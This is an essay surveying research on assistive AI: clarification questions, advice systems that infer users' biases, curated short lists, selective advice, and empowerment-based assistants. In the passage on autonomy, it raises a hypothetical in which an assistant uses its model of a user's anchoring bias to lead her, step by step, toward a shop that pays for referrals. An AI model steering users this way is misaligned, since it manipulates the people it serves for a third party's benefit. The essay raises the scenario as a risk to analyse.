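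*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops part of this idea in REVOIR, a system that decides when a language-model agent should ask for clarification. It represents what the user might want as statements in ordinary language. Users can set the penalties for reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong help. Joan could therefore raise the penalty for taking up her attention, and the agent would interrupt her less. This would give her some control over how often it consults her, which the original off-switch game doesn't offer.

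In REVOIR's experiments, the researchers simulated the user with a language model and gave it the user's preferences. This simulated user can always answer, so the experiments cannot show how large a real person's choice error would be.

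## An assistant that advises instead of acting

A person starting something new often can't answer questions about their preferences, even though a simulated user can always answer them. Suppose Joan is planning a day in a city she has never visited. Until she knows which museums there are, she can't say how many she would enjoy, or whether an hour of shopping would make her willing to visit a third. In *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021) use day-trip planning to argue that people work out what they want from a design by trying out versions of it. They point out that it can take hundreds of questions to learn a complex goal, and that most methods that rely on questions assume the goal doesn't change along the way.

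De Peuter and Kaski built their assistant for problems of this kind. They call the method AI-advised decision-making. As in an assistance game, the assistant infers the person's reward function while it helps, but it can only make suggestions. Each round has three steps:

1. The assistant suggests one change, such as adding a textile museum to the trip.
2. Joan makes whatever change she likes, which may or may not be the suggested one.
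3. The assistant observes her choice and updates its beliefs about her reward function and her biases.

The main addition is that this assistant starts with a set of possible biases and works out which ones Joan has. Earlier assistants, including the robot in the original assistance game, needed a complete account of how the person makes choices, apart from the reward function. For this one, the designer still has to supply the set of possible biases, a family of possible reward functions and a correct model of what each action does.

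### Two reasons to ignore a suggestion

The assistant predicts Joan's reaction with a model of how people take advice. In the model, she first picks the best change she can think of, a. She then compares it with the suggestion, a′, and switches with probability

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ × [Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

Q(a) is how good Joan believes a change to be, including what it lets her do later. A higher β₂ means she more reliably picks the better of the two. Finally, she uses the same rule to compare the result with leaving the trip as it is.

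In the day-trip experiment, a trip scores between 0 and 1. Each sight adds its visiting time as a fraction of a 12-hour day, multiplied by the fraction of its topics that interest Joan. The total is scaled down as tickets get more expensive. Suppose Joan is about to add a 30-minute visit to a clock tower, and the assistant suggests a 90-minute visit to a museum instead. Half the topics of each interest her. Ignoring tickets and later changes, the museum is worth 45/720 and the tower 15/720, a difference of 1/24. If β₂ is 24, she switches with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If she had been about to add the museum and the assistant had suggested the tower, she would have switched with probability 27%. If the difference in value were three times as large, these figures would be 95% and 5%, so she rarely makes serious mistakes.

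Some of the simulated people also have an anchoring bias, which makes them resist large changes to their plans. They won't consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route, however good it is. If Joan ignores a distant museum, she may dislike museums, or the museum may just be too far from her route for her to consider it.

Suggesting a nearby museum helps the assistant tell the two explanations apart. In this invented example, the assistant starts with a 50% chance that Joan likes museums and, independently, a 50% chance that she is anchored. Someone who isn't anchored accepts any museum 90% of the time if they like museums and 10% of the time otherwise. Someone who is anchored accepts nearby museums at the same rates but never accepts a distant one. Joan ignores a distant museum and then accepts a nearby one. The table compares an assistant that allows for anchoring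 with one that assumes nobody is anchored.

| | Joan likes museums (allowing for anchoring) | Joan is anchored | Joan likes museums (assuming no anchoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After she ignores the distant museum | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| After she accepts the nearby museum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first assistant should now suggest more museums near her route. The second assistant has learned nothing overall because it treated her refusal as strong evidence about her tastes.

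This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot identify preferences. The inference works because the designer has allowed for only one bias and specified exactly what it does. If the assistant thought that contrary people, who accept whatever they dislike, were just as common, it could learn nothing from Joan's two answers about whether she likes museums.

### How the assistant chooses what to suggest

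A suggestion can improve the trip, and Joan's response to it can help the planner make better suggestions later. If everybody would accept a suggestion, her accepting it reveals little about her. The planner weighs both benefits using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures.

The assistant draws one possible Joan from its current beliefs, with particular tastes and perhaps an anchoring bias. It tries a suggestion on her, simulates her reaction and any further rounds, and scores the outcome by that Joan's reward function. It then repeats this with other possible Joans, trying the suggestions that have scored well more often but still sometimes trying the others. Finally, it gives the real Joan the suggestion with the highest average score. Later suggestions in a simulation can depend on her reaction to the first, so the score of a suggestion that reveals something about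 her includes the benefit of the better advice that follows.

In the day-trip experiment, the planner ran 750,000 simulations for each suggestion and looked only two steps ahead. Planning one trip took about ten hours of processor time on average, far too long for someone waiting for a suggestion. Research.fi's *Real-time AI-assistance with computationally rational user models* describes a funded project to build assistants that reason about their users in real time, citing drug design as one area that needs them.

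### Planning a day trip

For the day-trip experiment, De Peuter and Kaski randomly generated 100 sights covering 20 topics. A simulated person added and removed sights, and software arranged the chosen ones into the shortest route. There were 75 runs, each with a new person and new sights, and about half of the people had the anchoring bias. The researchers compared advice with four alternatives:

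- The person planned without help.
- The assistant watched the person plan for a while, inferred their reward function and biases, and then planned the trip itself.
- The assistant asked the person to choose between pairs of trips, and then planned the trip itself.
- The assistant planned the trip itself by default but could hand a step back to the person when it was unsure. The paper calls this partial automation.

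They also tested their hybrid, which could change the trip directly too.

The main measure was the quality of the trip after a given number of interactions, meaning actions the person took or questions they answered. From 18 interactions onwards, advice alone produced significantly better trips than all four alternatives. The hybrid did so from 8 interactions onwards. Advice alone starts slowly because the person has to add every sight, whereas an automated planner needs few or no answers to fill the day.

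The researchers also counted every change to the trip, whoever made it, and started the automated planners with what they had learned from 30 earlier interactions. Even then, the planner that had learned by watching did better than the advising assistant for only about the first ten changes.

In a further 50 runs, nobody was anchored and the assistant knew this. Advice alone beat the alternatives from 9 interactions onwards, and letting the assistant change the trip directly gave no significant advantage. The hybrid's advantage in the main experiment therefore seems to come largely from bypassing people's anchoring. The hybrid could add distant sights that an anchored person would have refused to consider. Its changes also lengthened the route, which brought more sights within 500 metres of it.

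Inferring who was anchored also helped the assistant. One other version assumed that everybody was anchored and another assumed that nobody was, and after 11 interactions both did significantly worse. Before that, it hardly mattered whether a person was anchored, because interesting sights close to the route are good suggestions for anyone.

### Managing an inventory

Joan can remove a museum from her plan without penalty, but bad decisions in the second task have lasting effects. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated manager decides how much of three products to make before knowing the demand. Unsold goods cost money to store, and running out reduces future business. De Peuter and Kaski compare this to a bakery that sells out of croissants and loses customers to a competitor.

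The managers here vary in how optimistic or pessimistic they are. Each plans for a single level of demand, equal to the average plus a personal bias times the standard deviation. If a bakery sold 40 croissants a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, an optimist with a bias of 0.5 would plan for 45.

The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs, with later rounds counting slightly less.

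| Arrangement | Decisions the manager makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 50 | 123.7 |
| Partial automation | 0 | 163.1 |
| Learn by watching, then automate | 10 | 165.6 |
| Advice plus automation | Some | 175.0 |
| Advice alone | 50 | 185.5 |
| Automation with the true reward function | 0 | 187.6 |

Partial automation could have consulted the manager but never did. The learn-then-automate figure is for the best of several handover points.

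Advice alone did significantly better than every method that worked without the true reward function. It closed about 97% of the gap between the manager alone and automation with the true reward function, compared with about 66% for learning by watching. But advice took far more of the manager's time. With advice, the manager made 40 more decisions than when handing over after ten rounds and gained 19.9 more, or about 0.5 per extra decision. A manager whose time was worth more than that per decision would do better to hand over.

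When the manager gave very little effort, automating at once from the prior earned the highest reward. The hybrid did best from 19 decisions onwards, until advice alone overtook it at 50. The prior was probably a good guide because managers' objectives didn't differ much. The researchers had chosen the costs so that storing a product usually cost less than losing a sale, and the income from selling it easily covered either cost. That is enough information for an assistant to place sensible orders for almost any shop manager, whereas the fact that tourists have varied interests isn't enough to plan a good day for Joan.

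The researchers again tested versions that assumed what bias, if any, managers had instead of inferring it. These scored 179.9 when they assumed optimism, 175.5 when they assumed no bias and 173.3 when they assumed pessimism. All three scored significantly below the full assistant's 185.5 but above the 165.6 for learning and then automating. They kept about 39% to 72% of the full assistant's advantage over that method, so inferring the bias explains only part of the advantage.

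### Wrong advice and wrong actions

In the day-trip task, a bad action changes the trip, but a person can ignore a bad suggestion, so it usually does no damage. De Peuter and Kaski think this explains more of the gain from advising than what the assistant learns about the person. The advising assistant did learn slightly more, but they consider the difference too small to explain much of the gain.

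All the assistants in the day-trip task were somewhat wrong about what people wanted. A person could be interested or uninterested in each of 20 topics, which gives over a million combinations of tastes, but the assistant considered only 1,024 possible people in each run. If none of them matched the real person, it could only settle on an approximation. Late in the runs, the assistants had little uncertainty left but still made large errors. An automated planner would then fill the day with the wrong sights, while an adviser would make some poor suggestions and leave the person to add better ones.

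This explanation relies on people recognising bad advice. The simulated people did so because the acceptance formula made them likely to reject anything much worse than their own idea, but real people sometimes rely too heavily on suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that some biases could lead a person to follow bad advice, but say the assistant can allow for these biases if the designer includes them in the model.

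The main reason for caution about both experiments is that every simulated person behaved according to the model that the assistant used to interpret them. The assistant inferred who was anchored with 95% accuracy after two interactions, but it had already been given an exact description of what an anchored person would do. The experiments did not test what happens when the model of people's behaviour is wrong, and it could be wrong in several ways.

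The acceptance formula depends only on the values of the two options. But people's choices also depend on how they compare the options in front of them, as De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*. For instance, a museum may look more attractive beside a similar but worse one. Existing models capture these context effects, but they are hard to compute with, so methods for learning preferences have mostly used simpler formulas.

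The assistant also assumes that Joan reacts to advice in a fixed way. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) argue in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* that treating the assistant as the only decision-maker makes it harder to adapt to users who act strategically. If Joan turned down a museum she quite liked because she wanted to see fewer suggestions like it, the assistant would treat her refusal as evidence about that museum or about her biases.

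Finally, as in the original assistance game, the person's reward function stays the same. This fits poorly with the 2021 paper's argument that people develop their goals as they work. If she learns after an hour that two museums are enough, the assistant still treats her earlier enthusiasm as evidence of what she wants now.

### When a bias may be a preference

The hybrid's success with anchored people raises a question about autonomy. The simulated people's reward functions penalise distant sights only for the time it takes to walk there, so refusing to consider such sights is a mistake by construction, and overriding the refusal makes them better off. The real Joan might refuse because she has a bad knee, or because she would rather get to know one neighbourhood than cross a city, but her refusals would look the same in the data as the simulated people's mistakes.

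An adviser that mistook this preference for a bias would make some useless suggestions, but the hybrid would add the distant sights to Joan's trip. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that the hybrid loses some of the safety and control of advice alone. In this task Joan could still remove the sights afterwards, so she would lose little if she noticed them.

Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won’t crush human creativity*, a news article about this research, shows how easy it is to mistake a preference for a bias. In it, De Peuter describes anchoring as people's tendency to stick to the familiar, such as a trip plan that has worked before. Many travellers would call that a preference. The article also suggests that an assistant could safely assume that every trip to Paris should include the Eiffel Tower, but someone on a fifth visit may not want to see it again.

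De Peuter and Kaski themselves raise another risk, that an assistant could use an accurate model of a person's biases to weaken that person's control. Suppose a shop two kilometres away pays for referrals. An assistant whose model included Joan's 500-metre limit could suggest a café 400 metres along the way, then a viewpoint a little further on, until the shop was close enough for her to consider. She would have agreed to every step, but the same approach could also lead her to a museum she would love, so her agreement wouldn't show whose interests the suggestions served.

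Help with memory is easier to defend. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who choose sensibly but misremember what they have seen, like someone who looks for a phone in unlikely places after forgetting where they last used it. In their test, a simulated person sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to turn left or right depending on what the object was. The assistant watches the person's actions and considers several possible rates of forgetting. For each rate, it simulates what the person might remember and checks how well the resulting beliefs explain the latest action. The assistant recovered the true rate in fewer than 100 steps.

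The assistant could then learn when to remind the person of what they had seen and when to tell them which way to go. A reminder restores information the person once had and leaves the choice to them. People are more likely to agree that they have forgotten something than that their taste for nearby sights is a bias. This study was also a simulation, and the assistant knew the maze and, in general terms, how memories faded.

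### Evidence from human participants

Nobody seems to have tested AI-advised decision-making with real people yet. In a 2021 paper, De Peuter and colleagues report 200 runs of an earlier day-trip assistant. Assisted planners produced better trips and improved them faster than unassisted ones, but these planners were simulated too. De Peuter's estimate in the Aalto University article that such an assistant saves about a third of a designer's effort also comes from the simulated trips. He expects the method to be worthwhile mainly in fields such as drug design, where a team can reuse the same model of the problem for many products.

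The 2021 paper also includes an interface that could help real people judge advice. Each suggestion comes with a map of the resulting trip and shows how the trip's length and cost would change. Without this information, Joan would have to guess how much walking another museum would add, whereas a simulated planner can calculate it.

An experiment on a different task suggests that the frequency of advice matters too. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online participants each estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. They first made each estimate alone. One group then always saw an algorithm's estimate, a second saw it only when another algorithm predicted that it would improve on theirs (37% of the time), a third saw it at random times, and a fourth never saw it. Participants who saw the estimate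 could revise their own.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score | How often they accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When it was likely to help | 0.781 | 74% |

The score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates. Selective advice produced slightly but significantly better estimates than constant advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. People given selective advice wrongly predicted a violation for fewer of the defendants who kept to their terms (23%, compared with 38% under constant advice), but they missed more of those who broke them (51%, compared with 42%).

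Participants accepted advice more than twice as often when it came at random times as when it came every time, even though nobody had selected the randomly timed advice for quality. They may have paid more attention to advice they saw less often. The acceptance formula in De Peuter and Kaski's model has no term for how often the assistant gives advice, and their assistant makes a suggestion in every round. Real people might soon start to ignore it, and the assistant would then draw the wrong conclusions about their tastes.

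Noti and Chen could train their system to recognise helpful advice because they knew which past defendants had broken their terms. No such record exists for Joan's day out, so an assistant would have to rely on its own estimate of what she wants when deciding whether a suggestion was worth her attention.

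## Narrowing the options and leaving the choice to the person

A curator cuts a large set of options to a few, and the person picks one of them. Search engines, film services and navigation apps work roughly this way. This takes up much less of a person's attention than an adviser that makes a suggestion in every round. The person makes the final choice, but she can't choose an option the curator left out, and she may not know it existed.

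### A short list of restaurants

Suppose Joan has to pick one of ten unfamiliar restaurants. The best one for her is worth 10, the next 9, and so on down to 1. She has only menus and photographs to judge by, so she makes mistakes. She is four times as likely to pick any restaurant as the one just below it in her true ranking when she is alert, but only 1.5 times as likely when she is tired. These odds follow the same noisy-rationality formula as before, with two levels of noise. The table gives the average value of her choice when an app shows her all ten restaurants or a list of three.

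| What the app shows | Joan when tired | Joan when alert |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 8.18 | 9.67 |
| Her best three | 9.26 | 9.71 |
| Her first, second and fourth | 9.21 | 9.77 |
| Her second, third and fourth | 8.26 | 8.71 |

In the third row, the app confuses Joan's third choice with her fourth, but the list still helps her, whether she is tired or alert. In the last row, the app leaves out the best restaurant, and alert Joan would have done almost a point better without the list. Tired Joan still gains a little, because the list also removes the six worst restaurants, one of which she would otherwise have picked 18% of the time.

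When Joan is alert, the slightly wrong list is better than the list of her true top three. Her fourth choice is easier to reject than her third, so she picks it over the best two less often. When she is tired, she picks the weakest restaurant on the list fairly often, so it matters that this restaurant is worth 7 instead of 8.

### When a misaligned curator helps

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study this kind of curator in general. The curator has its own true ranking of the items, draws a noisy version of it and shows the top k. The person draws a noisy version of her own true ranking and picks whichever item on the list comes highest. Curator and person are misaligned if their true rankings differ, however noisy either of them is. For much of the paper, the noise follows the Mallows model:

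P(ranking) ∝ exp(−φ × d)

Here d is the number of pairs that the noisy ranking puts in the wrong order, and φ measures accuracy. When φ = 1, each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely.

The main theorem compares two curators that are identical except that one reverses the person's order for two items. If those are the two items she values least, she does better with the curator that reverses them. If one is her favourite and the other is worth less to her, she does worse with it. The reversal makes the curator show the poorer item more often and the better one less often. She is less likely to pick the poorer item by mistake than the better one, so she becomes more likely to pick something else on the list.

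The paper's simplest example has three driving routes. Alice mistakes the second-best route for the best 10% of the time, but never confuses the best with the worst. She therefore picks the best route 90% of the time if an app shows her the top two, and every time if it shows her the best and the worst. When only the favourite has any value, the ideal curator ranks it first and then the other items from worst to best.

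For items in the middle of the ranking, whether reversing two of them helps the person depends on how often she errs. A reversal can help a reasonably accurate person if the two items are far apart in her ranking and something else on offer is worth much more than either. It hurts someone who errs very often, and it hurts anyone if both items are nearly as good as her favourite. Song and colleagues also compare two curators of ten items, one with the person's own ranking and one that reverses her bottom five. Which curator is better depends on how accurate the person and the curators are.

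In their discussion, Song and colleagues suggest that designers should put less weight on alignment when people know their own preferences less well. Their theorems only partly support this. A person who never makes mistakes gains nothing from a misaligned list, and a person who makes many is worse off with one unless the curator is wrong only about the items she values least. Misalignment in the middle of the ranking therefore helps people who make some mistakes but not too many.

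The result is better treated as a reason not to worry much about a curator's errors lower down the ranking than as a design method. It requires the curator to be right about the person's favourite and wrong about the rest, and a designer who was certain of the favourite could show that option alone.

The model also assumes that the order of the list makes no difference and that one option doesn't change how another looks. The researchers say the first assumption is almost certainly false. The second leaves out the context effects that De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues describe, which a curator could exploit. For example, an estate agent who shows a buyer two dismal flats before the one he wants to sell may make that one look better than it is.

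### One list for many people

A single curator often serves people with different tastes. Song and colleagues show that the curator can maximise average welfare without randomising, because some fixed list is at least as good on average as any mixture of lists. But if 99% of users share one taste and 1% have the opposite, that list suits the majority and can leave the 1% worse off than if they had chosen on their own.

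The paper's stricter standard, called uplift, requires every type of person to do better with the curator than without it. Sometimes only a slightly random curator can meet it. If the list occasionally includes the minority's favourite, those who want it will probably pick it, and most of the others will ignore it. In one set of simulations, requiring uplift reduced the highest achievable welfare by at most 0.035, from 0.989 to 0.954. Where people's favourites differ too much to fit on one short list, no curator achieves uplift.

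The researchers also used about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi to design a menu of three kinds out of five. They treated the rankings as people's true preferences and simulated the mistakes. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, all the menus they tested helped a smaller share of people. At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest average welfare helped substantially fewer people than a menu based on the most common ranking. The case for a short menu is therefore strongest where people choose badly from a long one, as Joan does when she is tired.

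### Narrowed choices in a wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested narrowed choices in an experiment with 1,600 participants recruited online. Each participant played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a 10 × 10 grid of tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random to neighbouring tiles, more easily where there are more trees. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

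The researchers first trained an AI to play the game alone. In the experiment, it gave every burning tile a value between 0 and 1, estimating how well the game would go if the player put that tile out. Players could select only tiles whose value was within a margin, ε, of the best. If four tiles had values of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, a margin of 0.1 would leave the first two. The system also added a small random boost to every value except the best. With ε = 1 players could choose any burning tile, and with ε = 0 they could do little except follow the AI.

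With the best margin, around 0.1, players' total reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI's. The reward subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire, with later losses counting slightly less, so these percentages can be read as reductions in loss, which is how the table converts them.

| Who chose the tile | Loss (people alone = 100) |
|---|---|
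| People, from all burning tiles | 100 |
| The AI | about 72 |
| People, from the narrowed set | about 70 |

Most of the improvement over people alone therefore came from the AI, which was already much better at the game. The remaining gain is small but statistically significant. It may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best of about 40 margins using the same games they used to measure the gain. Still, it shows that the players contributed something when they chose among tiles the AI rated nearly equal.

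The usual approach is to show people a recommendation and let them decide when to trust it, which they often do badly. Players cannot override Straitouri and colleagues' system, so they don't have to make that decision. But a player who saw that an excluded tile was crucial could not select it. The margin determines how much freedom players have, and the researchers treat it as a setting to adjust for a higher score. Their algorithm for finding the best margin tries a few values, discards the ranges that do clearly worse and searches the rest more finely.

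All of this depended on a known score. The AI trained on essentially the same goal the players had, and the researchers could measure how well each margin worked. The experiment is good evidence that people and an AI can correct each other's mistakes about how to reach an agreed goal, but only indirect evidence about preferences the system can't observe. A restaurant app has no score for Joan's evening, so it could not tell whether a list of three served her better than a list of six.

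### Recommendations that are costly to reject

A curator can restrict a choice by leaving options out, or it can keep every option open but make one harder to refuse. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. A doctor who skips a recommended test and misses an illness may face an audit or a complaint. Even if she doesn't, she may feel worse about the error because she went against the advice.

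Suppose that an unnecessary test costs 1 and a missed illness costs 4. The doctor should skip the test if the probability of illness is below

1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Now suppose that missing an illness after rejecting a recommendation to test costs her another 5 personally. She will skip the test only if the probability is below

1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

Suppose a patient has a 15% probability of illness after the doctor has accounted for the information in the recommendation. Skipping the test has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, and ordering it has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The doctor still orders the test because, for her, the expected loss from skipping it is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. The recommendation has therefore changed her decision beyond what its information justified.

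It also hides what she knows, because her decision no longer reflects anything she may have noticed in the consulting room that the algorithm had no access to. The same problem would affect a system that learns preferences from choices. If Joan accepts a recommended restaurant because turning it down is awkward, the app will record a preference she doesn't have.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm should less often give the recommendation that carries a penalty if rejected, and should sometimes give none. It would withhold its recommendation when its prediction least clearly favoured one option. The doctor could still infer that the case was borderline, and she could use her own information without a penalty for disagreeing. If the algorithm normally shows a risk score, withholding it loses some information, so this helps only where the score was not very informative. The remedy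 reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

This is a theoretical model, and people also follow bad advice when nobody will penalise them for rejecting it. Noti and Chen reanalysed an earlier experiment in which online participants estimated defendants' risk before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. In 36% of cases, the participant's first estimate was strictly better than the algorithm's. In 32% of those cases, the participant made it worse after seeing the algorithm's. Misplaced trust could explain this just as well as a penalty for departing from the default. Even suggesting only the best actions for a task can leave people worse off than no help, as Dieckow and Murena (2026) find in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*.

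### Varying and withholding help

Selective advice improved people's estimates in Noti and Chen's experiment, but this only partly tests the remedy, because the system showed advice based on whether it seemed likely to help, not on the algorithm's confidence. The system used the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate to predict whether the algorithm was closer to the truth. It had learned to do this from 6,250 earlier estimates and was right 74% of the time. Another group saw the advice exactly when it was closer to the truth, which the researchers could arrange because they knew the outcomes. That group scored 0.825, well above both the people using the learned system and the algorithm alone.

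Constant advice also changed the estimates people made before seeing the advice. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. People without advice did so in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than usual. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped giving zero, while those with selective advice still gave it 11% of the time. Selective advice therefore preserved a strength that the algorithm lacked. However, the participants were online workers, and judges with years of experience might be less easily influenced.

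*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) varied the kind of help as well as its timing. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. It took account of what the participant seemed to know and their "need for cognition" (how much they enjoy effortful thinking).

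The researchers collected answers from 142 people who received the four kinds of help at random. From these they estimated which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, by the reward

r = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

where p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a question on the same topic correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 makes the system aim for accuracy now, and setting it to 1 makes it aim for learning.

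In the first experiment, with 316 people, the accuracy version did better than a system that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. People with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the accuracy version, compared with 59% on their own and 71.4% for the AI alone. In the second experiment, with 964 people, the accuracy version again did better than constant recommendations, as well as constant explanations and a random mix of help.

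These gains depended on the researchers telling the system whether the AI's answer to each question was right, as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty. No real system would have this information, which let the accuracy version show correct recommendations and withhold wrong ones. Noti and Chen's learned system had to predict when advice would help, so its smaller gain is a better guide to what to expect in practice.

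Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version, but this did not happen again in the second. Letting people choose when to ask for help didn't solve the problem either, because those with a low need for cognition rarely pressed the button. Explanations without recommendations led to more over-reliance on the AI when it was wrong than the other kinds of help did, but they were also the main form of help in the learning version, with which this group had learned more in the first experiment.

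Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports that a journal has now published the research. The experiments the school describes appear to be the same as those in the 2024 paper, since the numbers of participants match. In the school's account, Buçinca says that laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on a human overseer to catch an algorithm's errors, and that poorly designed help can undermine that oversight.

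The best value of λ depends on what the person wants. Someone choosing exercises for an injured parent tonight may only want the right answer, while a trainee physiotherapist may accept a few more mistakes in order to learn. The researchers set λ for everyone in a group, and a system can't tell from a person's need for cognition which of these they want. It could ask, and the answer would probably be more reliable than most stated preferences, since people usually know whether they are trying to learn or just get a task done.

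## Assistants that widen what a person can do

A system that can't tell what a user wants could try to increase what she can do. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) gives the example of someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end or move the objects so that she can walk. Carrying her helps only if the robot knows where she is going, but it can clear the hallway without knowing that, and she still acts for herself.

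Du and colleagues' assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, so the assistant, unlike a robot in an assistance game, doesn't have to estimate the person's goal.

### Measuring influence over what happens next

Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions, A, and a later state of the world, S:

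I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before seeing what the person does, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty after seeing it. In the standard definition, A is a sequence of actions, and the probabilities of the possible sequences are those that maximise H(S) − H(S | A).

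Suppose Joan is about to leave a room in which every exit leads somewhere different.

| Exits she can reach | Uncertainty before she chooses | Uncertainty after she chooses | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Four | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Four, but a crowd outside carries her to one of the four places at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

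With n reliable exits, her empowerment is log₂ n. In the last row, many things can happen, but her actions don't affect which one does, so her empowerment is zero.

An assistant that maximises this measure is selective about the options it adds. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot controls four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal wrongly guesses B and opens only that door. One that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she wouldn't fit through it, and leaves D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

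### From blocked squares to a shared kitchen

Du and colleagues first compared the two approaches on a grid. A simulated person started in the centre with a heavy block on each side and tried to reach a goal square. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
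| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the person's goal worked best when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem, but its users took longer to reach the goal.

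The researchers then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so they estimated it roughly by simulating ten random sequences of actions from each position and measuring how widely the final positions varied. Twenty participants each played 50 games with a software copilot trained with this measure as a bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the first copilot and 17% with the second. The first copilot had learned to steady the craft without being programmed to.

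Both copilots also earned points in training for landing on the target, which they couldn't see. The experiment therefore tests empowerment as an addition to an ordinary task reward, and doesn't show that empowerment would be enough on its own. Participants rated their control over the craft higher with the empowerment bonus, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

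*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to larger environments. Its measure, effective empowerment, uses the probabilities of the person's actual choices instead of those that would give the highest value. If Joan takes one of the four exits 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, her effective empowerment is about 1.36 bits. If she always takes the same exit, it is zero, so the assistant has no reason to keep the other three open, even if she values being able to use them.

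The assistant estimates the measure by learning to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action. Its reward is how much knowing the action improves the prediction, since a larger improvement means the person has more influence.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of reward:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

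Here e is about 2.72, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The proof assumes that she is noisily rational, that she and the assistant could together reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. This is the least realistic assumption, because no cook cares about most arrangements of a kitchen. The average covers all those reward functions, so an assistant could do well on average and still get in the way of the person it is helping.

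In tests on Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, the assistant passed ingredients to a simulated cook, and no real people took part. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, compared with 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward. The assistant also did best in the two other layouts. Du and colleagues' method scored only 5 in the cramped kitchen, which supports the claim that the method doesn't scale.

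### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next piece of code. They commonly complain that an assistant writes a long block containing one wrong assumption, which they accept and then have to fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant called Empower to write only what is predictable and leave the rest to the programmer.

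A person's next action can't carry more information about the future than the action itself contains, so the action's entropy is an upper limit on its effective empowerment. If anyone could guess the next few words of a program, typing them gives the programmer little influence, and an assistant may as well do it.

To prepare the training examples, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each following token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. The researchers multiply these probabilities together and keep the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold, such as 0.5. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and stop.

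| Token | Probability | Product so far | In the training example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.855 | Yes |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.23 | No |

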